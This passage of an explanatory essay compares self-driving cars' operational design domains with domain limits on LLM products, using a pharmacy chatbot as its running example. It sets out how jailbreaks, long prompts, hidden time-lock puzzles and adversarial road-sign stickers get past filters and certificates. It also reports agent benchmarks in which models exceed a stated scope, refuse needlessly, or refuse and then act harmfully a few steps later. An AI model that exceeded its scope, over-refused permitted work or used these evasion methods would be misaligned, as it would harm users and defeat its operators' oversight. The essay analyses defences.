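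These are 2025 models, and newer evidence comes mostly from agents. *ScopeBench* (2026) ran eight models on tasks with a stated scope and a goal that tempted them to exceed it. They stayed within scope in 34.4% to 86.7% of runs. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10 percentage points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 35.6 points higher on staying within scope, but the most capable of the eight models differed widely in how well they stayed within scope. Because the tasks were designed to tempt the models, the results don't show how often agents exceed their scope in everyday use. They do suggest that a company can't rely on a stated scope alone when the agent has the tools to exceed it.

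### Domain certification

Every method so far has a measured failure rate, which a new trick could raise. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) proposes a limit that holds for every possible prompt.

The method uses two models. A large model L writes the answers, and a much smaller guide model G is trained only on data from the domain. G does not receive the user's prompt, so the user cannot manipulate it directly. It only assigns each proposed answer y a probability G(y), which is high for typical in-domain text and tiny for anything else.

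Let L(y|x) be the probability that the large model produces answer y to prompt x, and let N be the length of y in tokens. The system releases y only if

L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y)

where the developer chooses the number k. Otherwise it discards y and the large model tries again, up to T times. If no answer passes, the system abstains.

The guarantee follows from considering one attempt. If L(y|x) is above the limit, the system never releases y, so the probability of releasing it is zero. If L(y|x) is at or below the limit, the probability of releasing y is the probability that the large model writes it, which is at most 2^(kN) × G(y). In both cases, a single attempt releases y with a probability of at most 2^(kN) × G(y). The probability of releasing y in any of T attempts is at most the sum over the attempts:

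P(release y | x) ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y)

The prompt x does not appear on the right-hand side, so the limit is the same for every prompt.

For example, suppose k = 2, so that the large model may give an answer up to four times the guide's probability for each token. Consider two answers of ten tokens, with a prompt for which the large model gives every token a probability of 0.1. The guide gives each token of the in-domain answer 0.05, a ratio of two, so the system releases it. The guide gives each token of an answer about tax fraud only 0.01, a ratio of ten, so the system rejects it. For any other prompt, the probability of releasing the tax fraud answer in one attempt is at most

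4¹⁰ × 0.01¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹⁴

and with five attempts it is at most about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴.

An attacker normally looks for a prompt that makes the forbidden answer as likely as possible. Here, a prompt such as "Repeat after me", followed by the answer, makes the answer so likely that it fails the test. The attacker instead has to find a prompt that makes the large model *unlikely* to give the answer, and then hope that the model gives it anyway.

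### One answer or all of them

The limit of 10⁻¹⁴ applies to one exact sequence of ten tokens, but there are many ways to word advice on tax fraud. Suppose that at each of the ten positions, 16 tokens would serve equally well, each with a guide probability of 0.01. That makes 16¹⁰ wordings, or about 1.1 × 10¹². Their limits add up to about 1.2% for a single attempt, which is a poor guarantee against a determined attacker.

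With 25 choices at each position, the limits add up to 100%, which guarantees nothing. Yet the guide model itself would produce one of these wordings only about once in a million attempts, since 0.25¹⁰ is roughly 10⁻⁶. More generally, if G(F) is the total probability that the guide gives to all unwanted answers of length N, the limit on releasing any of them is

T × 2^(kN) × G(F)

The factor 2^(kN) is about a million for ten tokens and about a trillion for 20. To bring the total for ten-token answers below one in 100,000, the developer would have to show that G(F) is below about 10⁻¹¹. Showing that by sampling would require about 300 billion answers from the guide, none of them unwanted.

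Emde and colleagues note that nobody can sum the limits over all unwanted answers, because there are too many and the set is hard to define. They instead report the largest individual limit in a finite collection of unwanted answers. In their example, a company handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one unwanted answer from the collection per year, for which they recommend a limit of 10⁻⁹. Ten requests a second is about 315 million a year, so any particular answer would appear at most about once in three years. But if the collection held 1,000 answers that all reached the limit, the total could be as high as 315 a year. The true figure could be far lower, but the certificate does not establish that.

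In their medical experiment, the large model was Llama-3-8B and the guide had 184 million parameters. The unwanted answers were answers to general-knowledge questions. With a limit of 10⁻⁵ for each unwanted answer, the system rejected 15% of proper medical answers. The unrestricted model scored 73.4% on a benchmark of medical research questions, and the score fell to 66.7% with a limit of 10⁻⁵ and to 47.7% with a limit of 10⁻¹⁰. Meeting the 10⁻⁹ limit that their hypothetical company needs would therefore lower the score considerably.

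Not seeing the prompt protects the guide from manipulation but also causes mistakes. In Emde and colleagues' example of a tax adviser, "Once a year" is a good answer to how often a tax report is due, so the system might also release it as an answer to how often to shower. The guide may also fail to distinguish sentences with similar wording and opposite meanings. For the pharmacy, "You can take these together" and "You can't take these together" are both typical sentences about medicines, and the wrong one could kill somebody. Domain certification can limit answers about tax fraud, but it gives little protection against bad advice about medicines, so the pharmacy would still need its dose monitor. Certification would also require the large model's exact probability for every answer, which a supplier may not provide.

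### Assuring the detector

The pharmacy could instead seek a guarantee about how often its detector is wrong. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) derives one for a language model that judges whether another model's answers are safe. The guarantee is an upper limit on the judge's average error on new cases, based on its errors on a sample and its complexity.

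It applies only while the model that writes the answers, its system prompt, the way it generates text and the mix of prompts stay the same. The sample may include attacks, but a new attack that becomes popular later would change the mix.

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) shows how much a change in the mix of questions can matter. The models answered a question only when their stated confidence was above a threshold, and otherwise deferred. The researchers used a set of school science questions to choose thresholds so that at most 20% of the answers would be wrong. They applied the same thresholds to questions that invite common misconceptions. One model exceeded the limit by 1.3 percentage points and another by 29.6, so about half of the second model's answers were wrong.

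Christensen and colleagues avoided trained detectors because these need ODDs of their own. This requirement is mild for a rain sensor or an altimeter, because rain does not change when a car enters a new market. But a text detector's operating conditions include what customers are asking about, which the company has to keep sampling.

### Refusal as a safe stop

A language model's equivalent of a minimal risk manoeuvre is usually a refusal. A chatbot's refusal is less harmful than a car's stop, because a customer who gets no answer about a dog's medicine is no worse off than before, while a car that stops in a live lane can cause a crash.

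A bare refusal can leave a customer without help they need. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes a customer service agent that watches for signs of vulnerability and directs such customers to a better route, such as a direct phone line to a specialist team. A customer who asks the pharmacy assistant about an overdose needs something similar. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends testing for this explicitly. In one of its examples, a tool that answers questions about configuring clinical research software should refuse or redirect a user who asks it to recommend a treatment, even if it could give correct advice.

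Wrongful refusals also add up. If the pharmacy gets 1,000 questions a day and 950 are inside the domain, a filter that rejects 15% of proper answers, as in the medical experiment, sends about 143 of those 950 to pharmacists, when only the other 50 belong there. Pharmacists who get that many needless referrals may hurry through them, which weakens the fallback for the customers who need it.

Stopping is most difficult for agents, because they may be halfway through a task. If an agent that orders a pharmacy's stock makes 100 checked actions per task and the filter wrongly stops 0.5% of actions, the filter will interrupt about 39% of tasks. Some interruptions will come after the agent has cancelled the old order and before it has placed the new one, leaving the pharmacy without stock.

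Recent tests of agents have begun to count this kind of failure. *SABER* (2026) tested 13 models as coding agents in realistic project folders. In 12.5% of runs, the agent avoided harm only because it gave up, refused unnecessarily or could not do the task. *SABER* gave no credit for a blanket refusal when there was a clear, safe way to finish the work, which is a stricter standard than counting harmful actions alone.

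An agent can also refuse and then do the harmful thing a few steps later, so *BLINDSPOT* (2026) measures failures after a refusal separately. *AgentBoundary* (2026) points out that older tests of excessive refusal check only an agent's replies, not whether it used a permitted tool or made a forbidden change. It compares versions of the same task that differ only in a safety-critical condition. An agent that stops in every version is overcautious, and one that continues in every version is ignoring the boundary.

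Developers can make it safer for an agent to stop by grouping its actions into steps that it either completes or undoes. The stock agent could place the new order first and cancel the old one only after the supplier confirms. If the filter stops it in between, the pharmacy has two orders and can cancel one in the morning. Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone, so the agent has to check that they are within its domain before taking them.

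## Whether a declared domain limits an attacker

Suppose the ODD of a driverless taxi permits city streets, daylight, dry surfaces and speeds up to 50 km/h. Somebody puts a few stickers on a stop sign, and on a sunny afternoon the taxi fails to recognise the sign and drives into the junction. Every declared condition still holds, so there is no domain exit to trigger the taxi's fallback.

If a car can't reliably detect altered signs, adding "no altered signs" to the ODD would only let the carmaker say after a crash that it happened outside the domain. ISO expects a car to be able to check the attributes in its ODD, but a car that could reliably tell altered signs from ordinary ones would already have dealt with most of the attack.

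### Attackers in the car standards

*Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) lists the usual ODD categories as weather, road infrastructure, traffic participants, connectivity and vegetation. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) gives a similar list, based on the six-layer model from the PEGASUS project. These categories describe the car's surroundings, and they cover an attacker with stickers only as a pedestrian.

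ISO's specification on AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, covers dangerous behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware faults in a car's AI components. If an attacker puts stickers on a road sign and the car misreads it, the misreading is an inadequate output, so the specification arguably covers the resulting behaviour. But all three causes it lists are within the car, and they don't include the attacker.

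UN Regulation No. 155 addresses attackers by requiring carmakers to run a cybersecurity management system. Its examples of threats mostly concern hacked servers, false messages and tampered updates. Putting stickers on a road sign differs from most of these because the attacker never touches the car's computers.

Under ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard, engineers rate "attack feasibility", or how easy an attack would be to carry out. *Global Platform Update on ISO SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025), a presentation by the automotive engineering company HORIBA MIRA, describes a draft companion document under which engineers would also choose the feasibility rating they want after adding protections. The company expected this part to be guidance, not a requirement. Carmakers therefore describe attackers by effort, in separate security documents, much as Anthropic does for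 its classifiers. They don't rely on the ODD to stop attackers, as AI developers would if they expected one to stop jailbreaks.

### Tests on commercial cars

UC Irvine (2025) reported that multicoloured stickers on stop and speed limit signs could make the sign recognition in commercial cars miss real signs or detect signs that were not there. The underlying study, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), tested published attacks on four commercial vehicle models. Of 30 combinations of attack and vehicle function, 28 had no effect, but attacks on certain functions succeeded every time. The tests took place outdoors on sunny afternoons, conditions that almost any ODD would include.

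One reason for the many failures is that commercial systems often remember a sign once they have detected it. Suppose a car checks for a sign 60 times as it approaches, and that the checks are independent. Stickers that hide the sign in 95% of checks will hide it in all 60 only about 5% of the time, since 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046. A fake sign that is detected in just 5% of checks will be detected at least once about 95% of the time. The study's website, *commercial tsr test*, reports that the gap in success between making signs appear and hiding them can exceed 93 percentage points. Hiding a stop sign with stickers is therefore harder than making a fake sign appear, at least against cars with this kind of memory.

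Newer attacks of the easier kind succeed much more often. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes patterns that look like advertising or graffiti to people but that cars misclassify as traffic signs. The patterns succeeded 97% of the time against the sign recognition of two leading car brands, again on a sunny afternoon. In a separate test of the whole driving process, they triggered an unnecessary emergency stop every time.

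These figures show that the success rate depends heavily on the attack, which can change while the road, weather and light stay the same. Because the two studies used different vehicles and attacks, we can't conclude that cars in general became easier to fool between them.

Fooling one component doesn't always change what the car does. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time, yet had no effect once the full system tracked objects and planned its route. But it also cites work in which altered patches of road surface pushed cars out of their lane before a driver could react.

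Cars that can read text can also be misled by it. The Decoder describes a study in which printed signs with misleading text made an AI driving system ignore pedestrians in 81.8% of cases. This attack resembles hiding instructions in a web page that a chatbot reads.

Some of these weaknesses also cause trouble without an attacker. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how repeated patterns can cause errors in cameras' distance estimates. When researchers projected a checkerboard onto the back of a vehicle, the car behind estimated that part of the vehicle was close enough to trigger a response such as braking. A striped fence can have a similar effect. The fence is an ordinary triggering condition for the carmaker, and engineers who find it and fix the cause also stop attackers from exploiting the same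 weakness.

### Why the test record does not carry over to an attacker

A failure rate measured under one set of conditions can still say something about another. Let P(x) be the probability of meeting input x during testing, Q(x) its probability under the new conditions, and f(x) the chance that the system fails on it. Suppose that no input is more than w times likelier under the new conditions, so Q(x) ≤ w × P(x) for every x. If p is the failure rate in testing, then

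new failure rate = Σ Q(x) f(x) ≤ w × Σ P(x) f(x) = w × p

Suppose the pharmacy assistant gives one forbidden answer per 100,000 questions, and 10% of questions concern two or more medicines. In winter, when people buy more cold remedies, that share rises to 30%, but the mix of questions within each kind stays the same. No question becomes more than three times as likely, so the failure rate is at most three per 100,000. It could be much lower, since it would reach three only if every failure came from questions about two or more medicines.

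To stay within its limit of one per 100,000 all winter, the chain would have to show a rate below one per 300,000 beforehand. By the rule of three, that takes about 900,000 answers without a failure instead of 300,000. The chain could also test more questions about two medicines, which would lower w.

If the testers never sampled some kind of question, its probability in testing was zero and no value of w works. This is one reason to keep the domain close to what the testers covered.

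An attacker breaks the argument even inside the domain. Suppose one stop sign in 100 million carries, by chance, marks that hide it from the taxi, and that the taxi reads every other sign correctly. Testers who drive past 10 million signs have about a 90% chance of never meeting a bad one. Their record is excellent, and the true failure rate really is one in 100 million. Then somebody puts the same marks on the sign at a busy junction. For cars at that junction, the bad sign is 100 million times likelier than before, so the bound is

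w × p = 100,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 1

which allows the taxi to fail every time, and in this case it does. A bound of 1 tells the carmaker nothing.

The same goes for a jailbreak that ordinary customers would almost never type.

A very small domain avoids the problem because the attacker has little to choose from. If customers could only pick two of the pharmacy's 200 medicines from a menu, there would be 19,900 possible questions. Pharmacists could check an answer to each one, and the chain could store those answers and never let the model write a new one. An attacker could pick the worst pair, but the pharmacists would already have checked that answer. However, customers could no longer describe their symptoms or ask follow-up questions, and the chain probably wanted a chatbot so that they could.

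### Access, exposure and damage

A declared domain can still help against attackers by limiting who can reach the system, how often they can try, and what a successful attack lets them do.

Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an autonomous shuttle bus. If the operator moves it from a shared road to a dedicated, isolated track, the bus no longer needs a sophisticated AI system to perceive its surroundings. The change would also make attacks harder, since an attacker would have to get onto the track to show the bus a misleading sign, and a bus that doesn't read signs could not be fooled by one. Similarly, a stranger can't reach the pharmacy assistant by hiding instructions in a web page, because it reads only the chain's own leaflets.

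A carmaker can also use the domain to reject implausible inputs. Motorways don't have stop signs on the main carriageway, so a motorway system could ignore a stop sign unless its map or live traffic data gives a reason to expect one. Ma and colleagues mention that a fake 5 km/h limit on a fast road could cause rear-end collisions. The same check would catch that limit, but it would be less useful against a false 80 km/h limit, which is plausible.

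Limits on exposure reduce the number of attempts an attacker can make. If a filter stops 99% of independent attempts, an attacker with ten tries has about a 10% chance of getting through at least once, and one with 100 tries has about a 63% chance. The pharmacy could enforce ten tries per account, though an attacker may open more accounts.

The damage from a successful attack depends on what the domain allows the system to do. A car that brakes for a fake stop sign at 110 km/h takes about 108 metres to stop and may have a lorry behind it. At 30 km/h in a car park, it stops within about 14 metres. Software can have even firmer limits, because an access control outside the model still applies no matter what the attacker types.

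*SecODD* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents that defend computer networks. It specifies which machines, accounts and data an agent may affect, when the agent may act, how sensitive the data may be, and which responses the agent may use, from observing and raising an alert to shutting something down. If the agent may only observe and raise alerts on the payroll server, an attacker who deceives it cannot make it shut the server down.

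*SecODD* also allows exceptions. If there are signs of serious ransomware and a recent check has shown that a machine is genuine, the agent may temporarily be allowed to disconnect a production system that it normally could not touch. An attacker might try to fake those signs so that the agent takes the company offline. Any rule that widens a domain in an emergency gives attackers a reason to stage one, so the evidence for the emergency has to come from a source they can't easily reach.

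Attackers can also exploit a domain's limits by deliberately triggering the fallback, and a tighter domain gives them more ways to do so. Somebody who puts a traffic cone in front of a motorway car may force it to stop, and somebody who sends the pharmacy thousands of questions about dogs may leave the pharmacists too busy for real customers.

### Certificates for images

Ordinary testing measures an average failure rate, but an attacker can choose the inputs on which the model does worst. A certificate covers the worst case in a stated set of inputs. If a certificate covers every image within some distance of a photograph, it holds whichever of those images the attacker chooses.

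Randomised smoothing is one of the best-known ways to get such a certificate. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved its standard guarantee in 2019. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all, and gives the most common answer. If a share p of all possible noisy copies would get that answer, and p is more than a half, the answer stays the same for every altered image within a radius of

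R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The formula comes from asking how much a change of size d could reduce the winning share. Shifting the image also shifts the cloud of noisy copies around it, and the two clouds overlap heavily if d is small compared with σ. In the worst case, the share falls from p to

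Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

In the example, a change of size 0.5 could reduce the share from 99% to about 91%, and a change of size 1.16 could reduce it to 50%, where the guarantee ends.

The system has to estimate p because it can't run every possible noisy copy. If 299 copies all get the same answer, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that p is at least 0.99. If about 3,000 copies agree, the bound rises to 0.999 and the radius to 1.55. Ten times the computing therefore enlarges the radius by a third. Adding more noise would also enlarge it, but would make the copies harder for the model to recognise.

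The certificate's radius of 1.16 is small, so it covers faint changes spread across the whole image but not the stickers. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every colour value in the image, where each value runs from 0 to 1. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three values by 1, a distance of √3, or about 1.73, which is outside the radius. A sticker that covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes each value by 0.5 is at a distance of √300, or about 17, roughly 15 times the radius.

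Bloomfield and Rushby, in their 2025 revision, judged that such guarantees were available only for fairly simple systems, and not yet for the networks that detect objects for self-driving cars. More fundamentally, they object that robustness is the wrong property, because they want assurance that a car perceives accurately. If the classifier already misclassifies a stop sign as an advertisement, smoothing can certify that it will keep doing so under every small change to the input.

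### Certificates for prompts

Text has no noise as natural as the grain in a photograph, so researchers alter the prompt in other ways. SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and takes a majority vote on whether the attack succeeded. Its certificate, formalized in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), covers attacks that add a string of characters to a harmful request, and assumes that the attack always fails if at least k characters of that string change.

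Let α be the chance that one copy makes the attack fail. With N copies, the chance that at least half of them do is

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies from N. If α = 0.8 and N = 11, the defence works about 98.8% of the time.

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that real attacks rarely fail so abruptly. Their success rate falls gradually as more characters change. The paper therefore assumes only that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε once k characters have changed, which gives a weaker guarantee. If ε = 0.3 in the example, α falls from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the 11 copies stop the attack only about 66% of the time.

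*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that separates the fixed part of a prompt from the part an attacker can alter, deletes random pieces of the alterable part, and combines the model's answers. On Llama-3, the method cut the success rate of one family of automated attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%. The model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on ordinary requests, compared with 74.3% for methods that alter characters.

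The 1.2% is a measurement. The certificate covers any prompt that differs from a given one in at most a certain number of tokens. As a rough illustration of how deletion can give such a guarantee, suppose the alterable part has 100 tokens and each copy keeps 20 of them. If an attacker changes three tokens, the chance that a copy keeps none of the three is

(80 × 79 × 78) / (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 51%

At least 51% of copies are then the same as they would have been without the attack. If the model refused practically all copies of the original request, it still refuses a majority. If the attacker changes four tokens, only 40% of copies are sure to be unaffected and the guarantee disappears. Keeping five tokens per copy would extend the guarantee to 12 changes, but the model would have to understand a request from five tokens. Cheng and colleagues train their model to handle such short fragments.

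Real attacks often change more than three tokens, or even 12. A machine-generated string is often about 20 tokens long, and a person who wraps a request in a story may change every word. An attacker who alters a stop sign starts with a real sign, so "close to the original" has a clear meaning. A chatbot's user writes the whole prompt and doesn't have to start near one that the model refuses.

The guarantee seems to fit better when a third party can alter a few words of a document, but the right answer may depend on those words. If somebody deletes "not" from "do not take with aspirin" in a medicine leaflet, an assistant that follows the leaflet gives dangerous advice, and one whose answer never changes is ignoring the leaflet. Certificates like these make sense for refusals, where small changes should make no difference.

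Another option is to certify an average over a stated mix of prompts. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* certifies a judge on a collection of jailbreak attempts, which resembles real attacks much more closely than a few changed tokens do. When the mix changes, recomputing the certificate takes one pass over a newly labelled sample, which a company could do every week. Between recalculations, an attacker who finds one prompt that fools the judge can send it repeatedly, and the average gives no protection. Domain certification holds for every prompt, but each certificate covers only one exact wording of an answer.

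### Long prompts

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf et al., 2023) gives a reason to limit prompt length. It treats a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part, with a small weight on the bad part. Each sentence in the prompt that the bad part is more likely to produce than the good part increases that weight. If the two parts differ enough, some prompt will bring out the bad behaviour almost every time.

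In the simplest version, each sentence doubles the odds of the bad part. The table shows the bad part's weight after prompts of different lengths, for two starting weights.

| Sentences in the prompt | Starting at one in a billion | Starting at one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0001% | 0.0000001% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 30 | 52% | 0.1% |
| 40 | 99.9% | 52% |

If safety training makes bad behaviour a thousand times rarer, an attacker needs to write only about ten more sentences to elicit it. On this model, a pharmacy chatbot that accepts at most ten sentences is much safer than one that accepts 40, and the limit is easy to enforce. It has to apply to the whole conversation, because otherwise an attacker could spread 40 sentences over several messages.

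The result depends on strong assumptions. Real models may not behave like a mixture of two parts, and the bad part has to remain distinguishable from the good one however long the prompt becomes. If training removed the bad behaviour completely, its starting weight would be zero and no prompt would bring it out. The theorem shows that, under its assumptions, a long enough prompt can bring out the bad behaviour, but it doesn't prove that short prompts are safe. A single sentence that multiplied the odds by a billion would have the same effect as 30 weaker ones. A cap on prompt length therefore removes one route for attackers and needs testing against the others.

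### Filters that are weaker than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that there are models that no efficient filter can protect. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic puzzle that is quick to create and slow to solve. An attacker puts a harmful request in a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and then obeys the request, but a filter that runs much faster than the model can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

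The proof assumes that such puzzles exist, that the filter is much faster than the model, and that there are many possible innocent prompts. It also needs a model built to look for hidden puzzles and follow them. Ball and colleagues accept that this may be contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses have become real before, as when an attacker took more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. They conclude more broadly that filters outside a model can't make it safe. The theorem shows only that some models defeat every fast filter, so it is a reason for caution about ordinary models but doesn't prove the broader conclusion for them.

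A narrow domain weakens two of these assumptions. The menu with 19,900 questions leaves an attacker about 14 bits of choice, far too few to encode a puzzle. A short limit on free text has a similar effect, since English carries only about one bit per letter. If the assistant's model is small, the chain can run a filter that is just as powerful. The theorem doesn't cover filters that read the model's internal state, like the probe that Yunis and colleagues tested.

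Ball and colleagues also prove that filtering answers can be infeasible, even for a filter with more computing power than the model. This result assumes that harm is hard to recognise in the answer. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company drop certain kinds of client. They note that filtering answers is easy where harm is easy to recognise. A dose above the leaflet's maximum is easy to recognise, so the infeasibility result does not apply to the pharmacy's dose monitor, but it may apply to a general chatbot that writes business plans.

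### The parts of the car comparison that survive

A person who alters a road sign is usually a third party, and the passenger wants the car to notice, whereas a person who jailbreaks a chatbot is its user. The pharmacy's tick box for adults works for honest customers, but a person who wants dangerous advice will tick it, and will also type in English and name a listed medicine if the domain requires it. A condition that relies on the user's own report therefore does not limit an attacker, although it may still limit other users.

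Attacks on general-purpose models can also spread further and faster than attacks on vehicles. An altered road sign affects only the cars that pass it, and the attacker has to go there and risk being seen. A jailbreak posted online can reach every service built on the same model that afternoon. A pharmacy chain that checks its own domain carefully can still be vulnerable to an attack developed against a hotel's booking assistant.

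The parts of the ODD that work best against an attacker are those the operator enforces without the user's cooperation, such as the isolated track, the car park's speed limit, the list of leaflets and the cap on an agent's orders. These limits hold against an attacker for the same reason that they hold against bad luck. Searching for triggering conditions also remains useful, because the striped fence and the projected checkerboard trigger the same flaw.

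The statistical part does not apply to attackers. Waymo's 270 million miles are good evidence about ordinary traffic, but they include only the altered signs that people happened to put up. The pharmacy's 300,000 clean answers have the same limitation. To cover attackers, the pharmacy chain would need a separate line in its claim, supported by hours of skilled testing or by a certificate for a stated set of prompts, and would have to renew that line whenever someone found a new attack.
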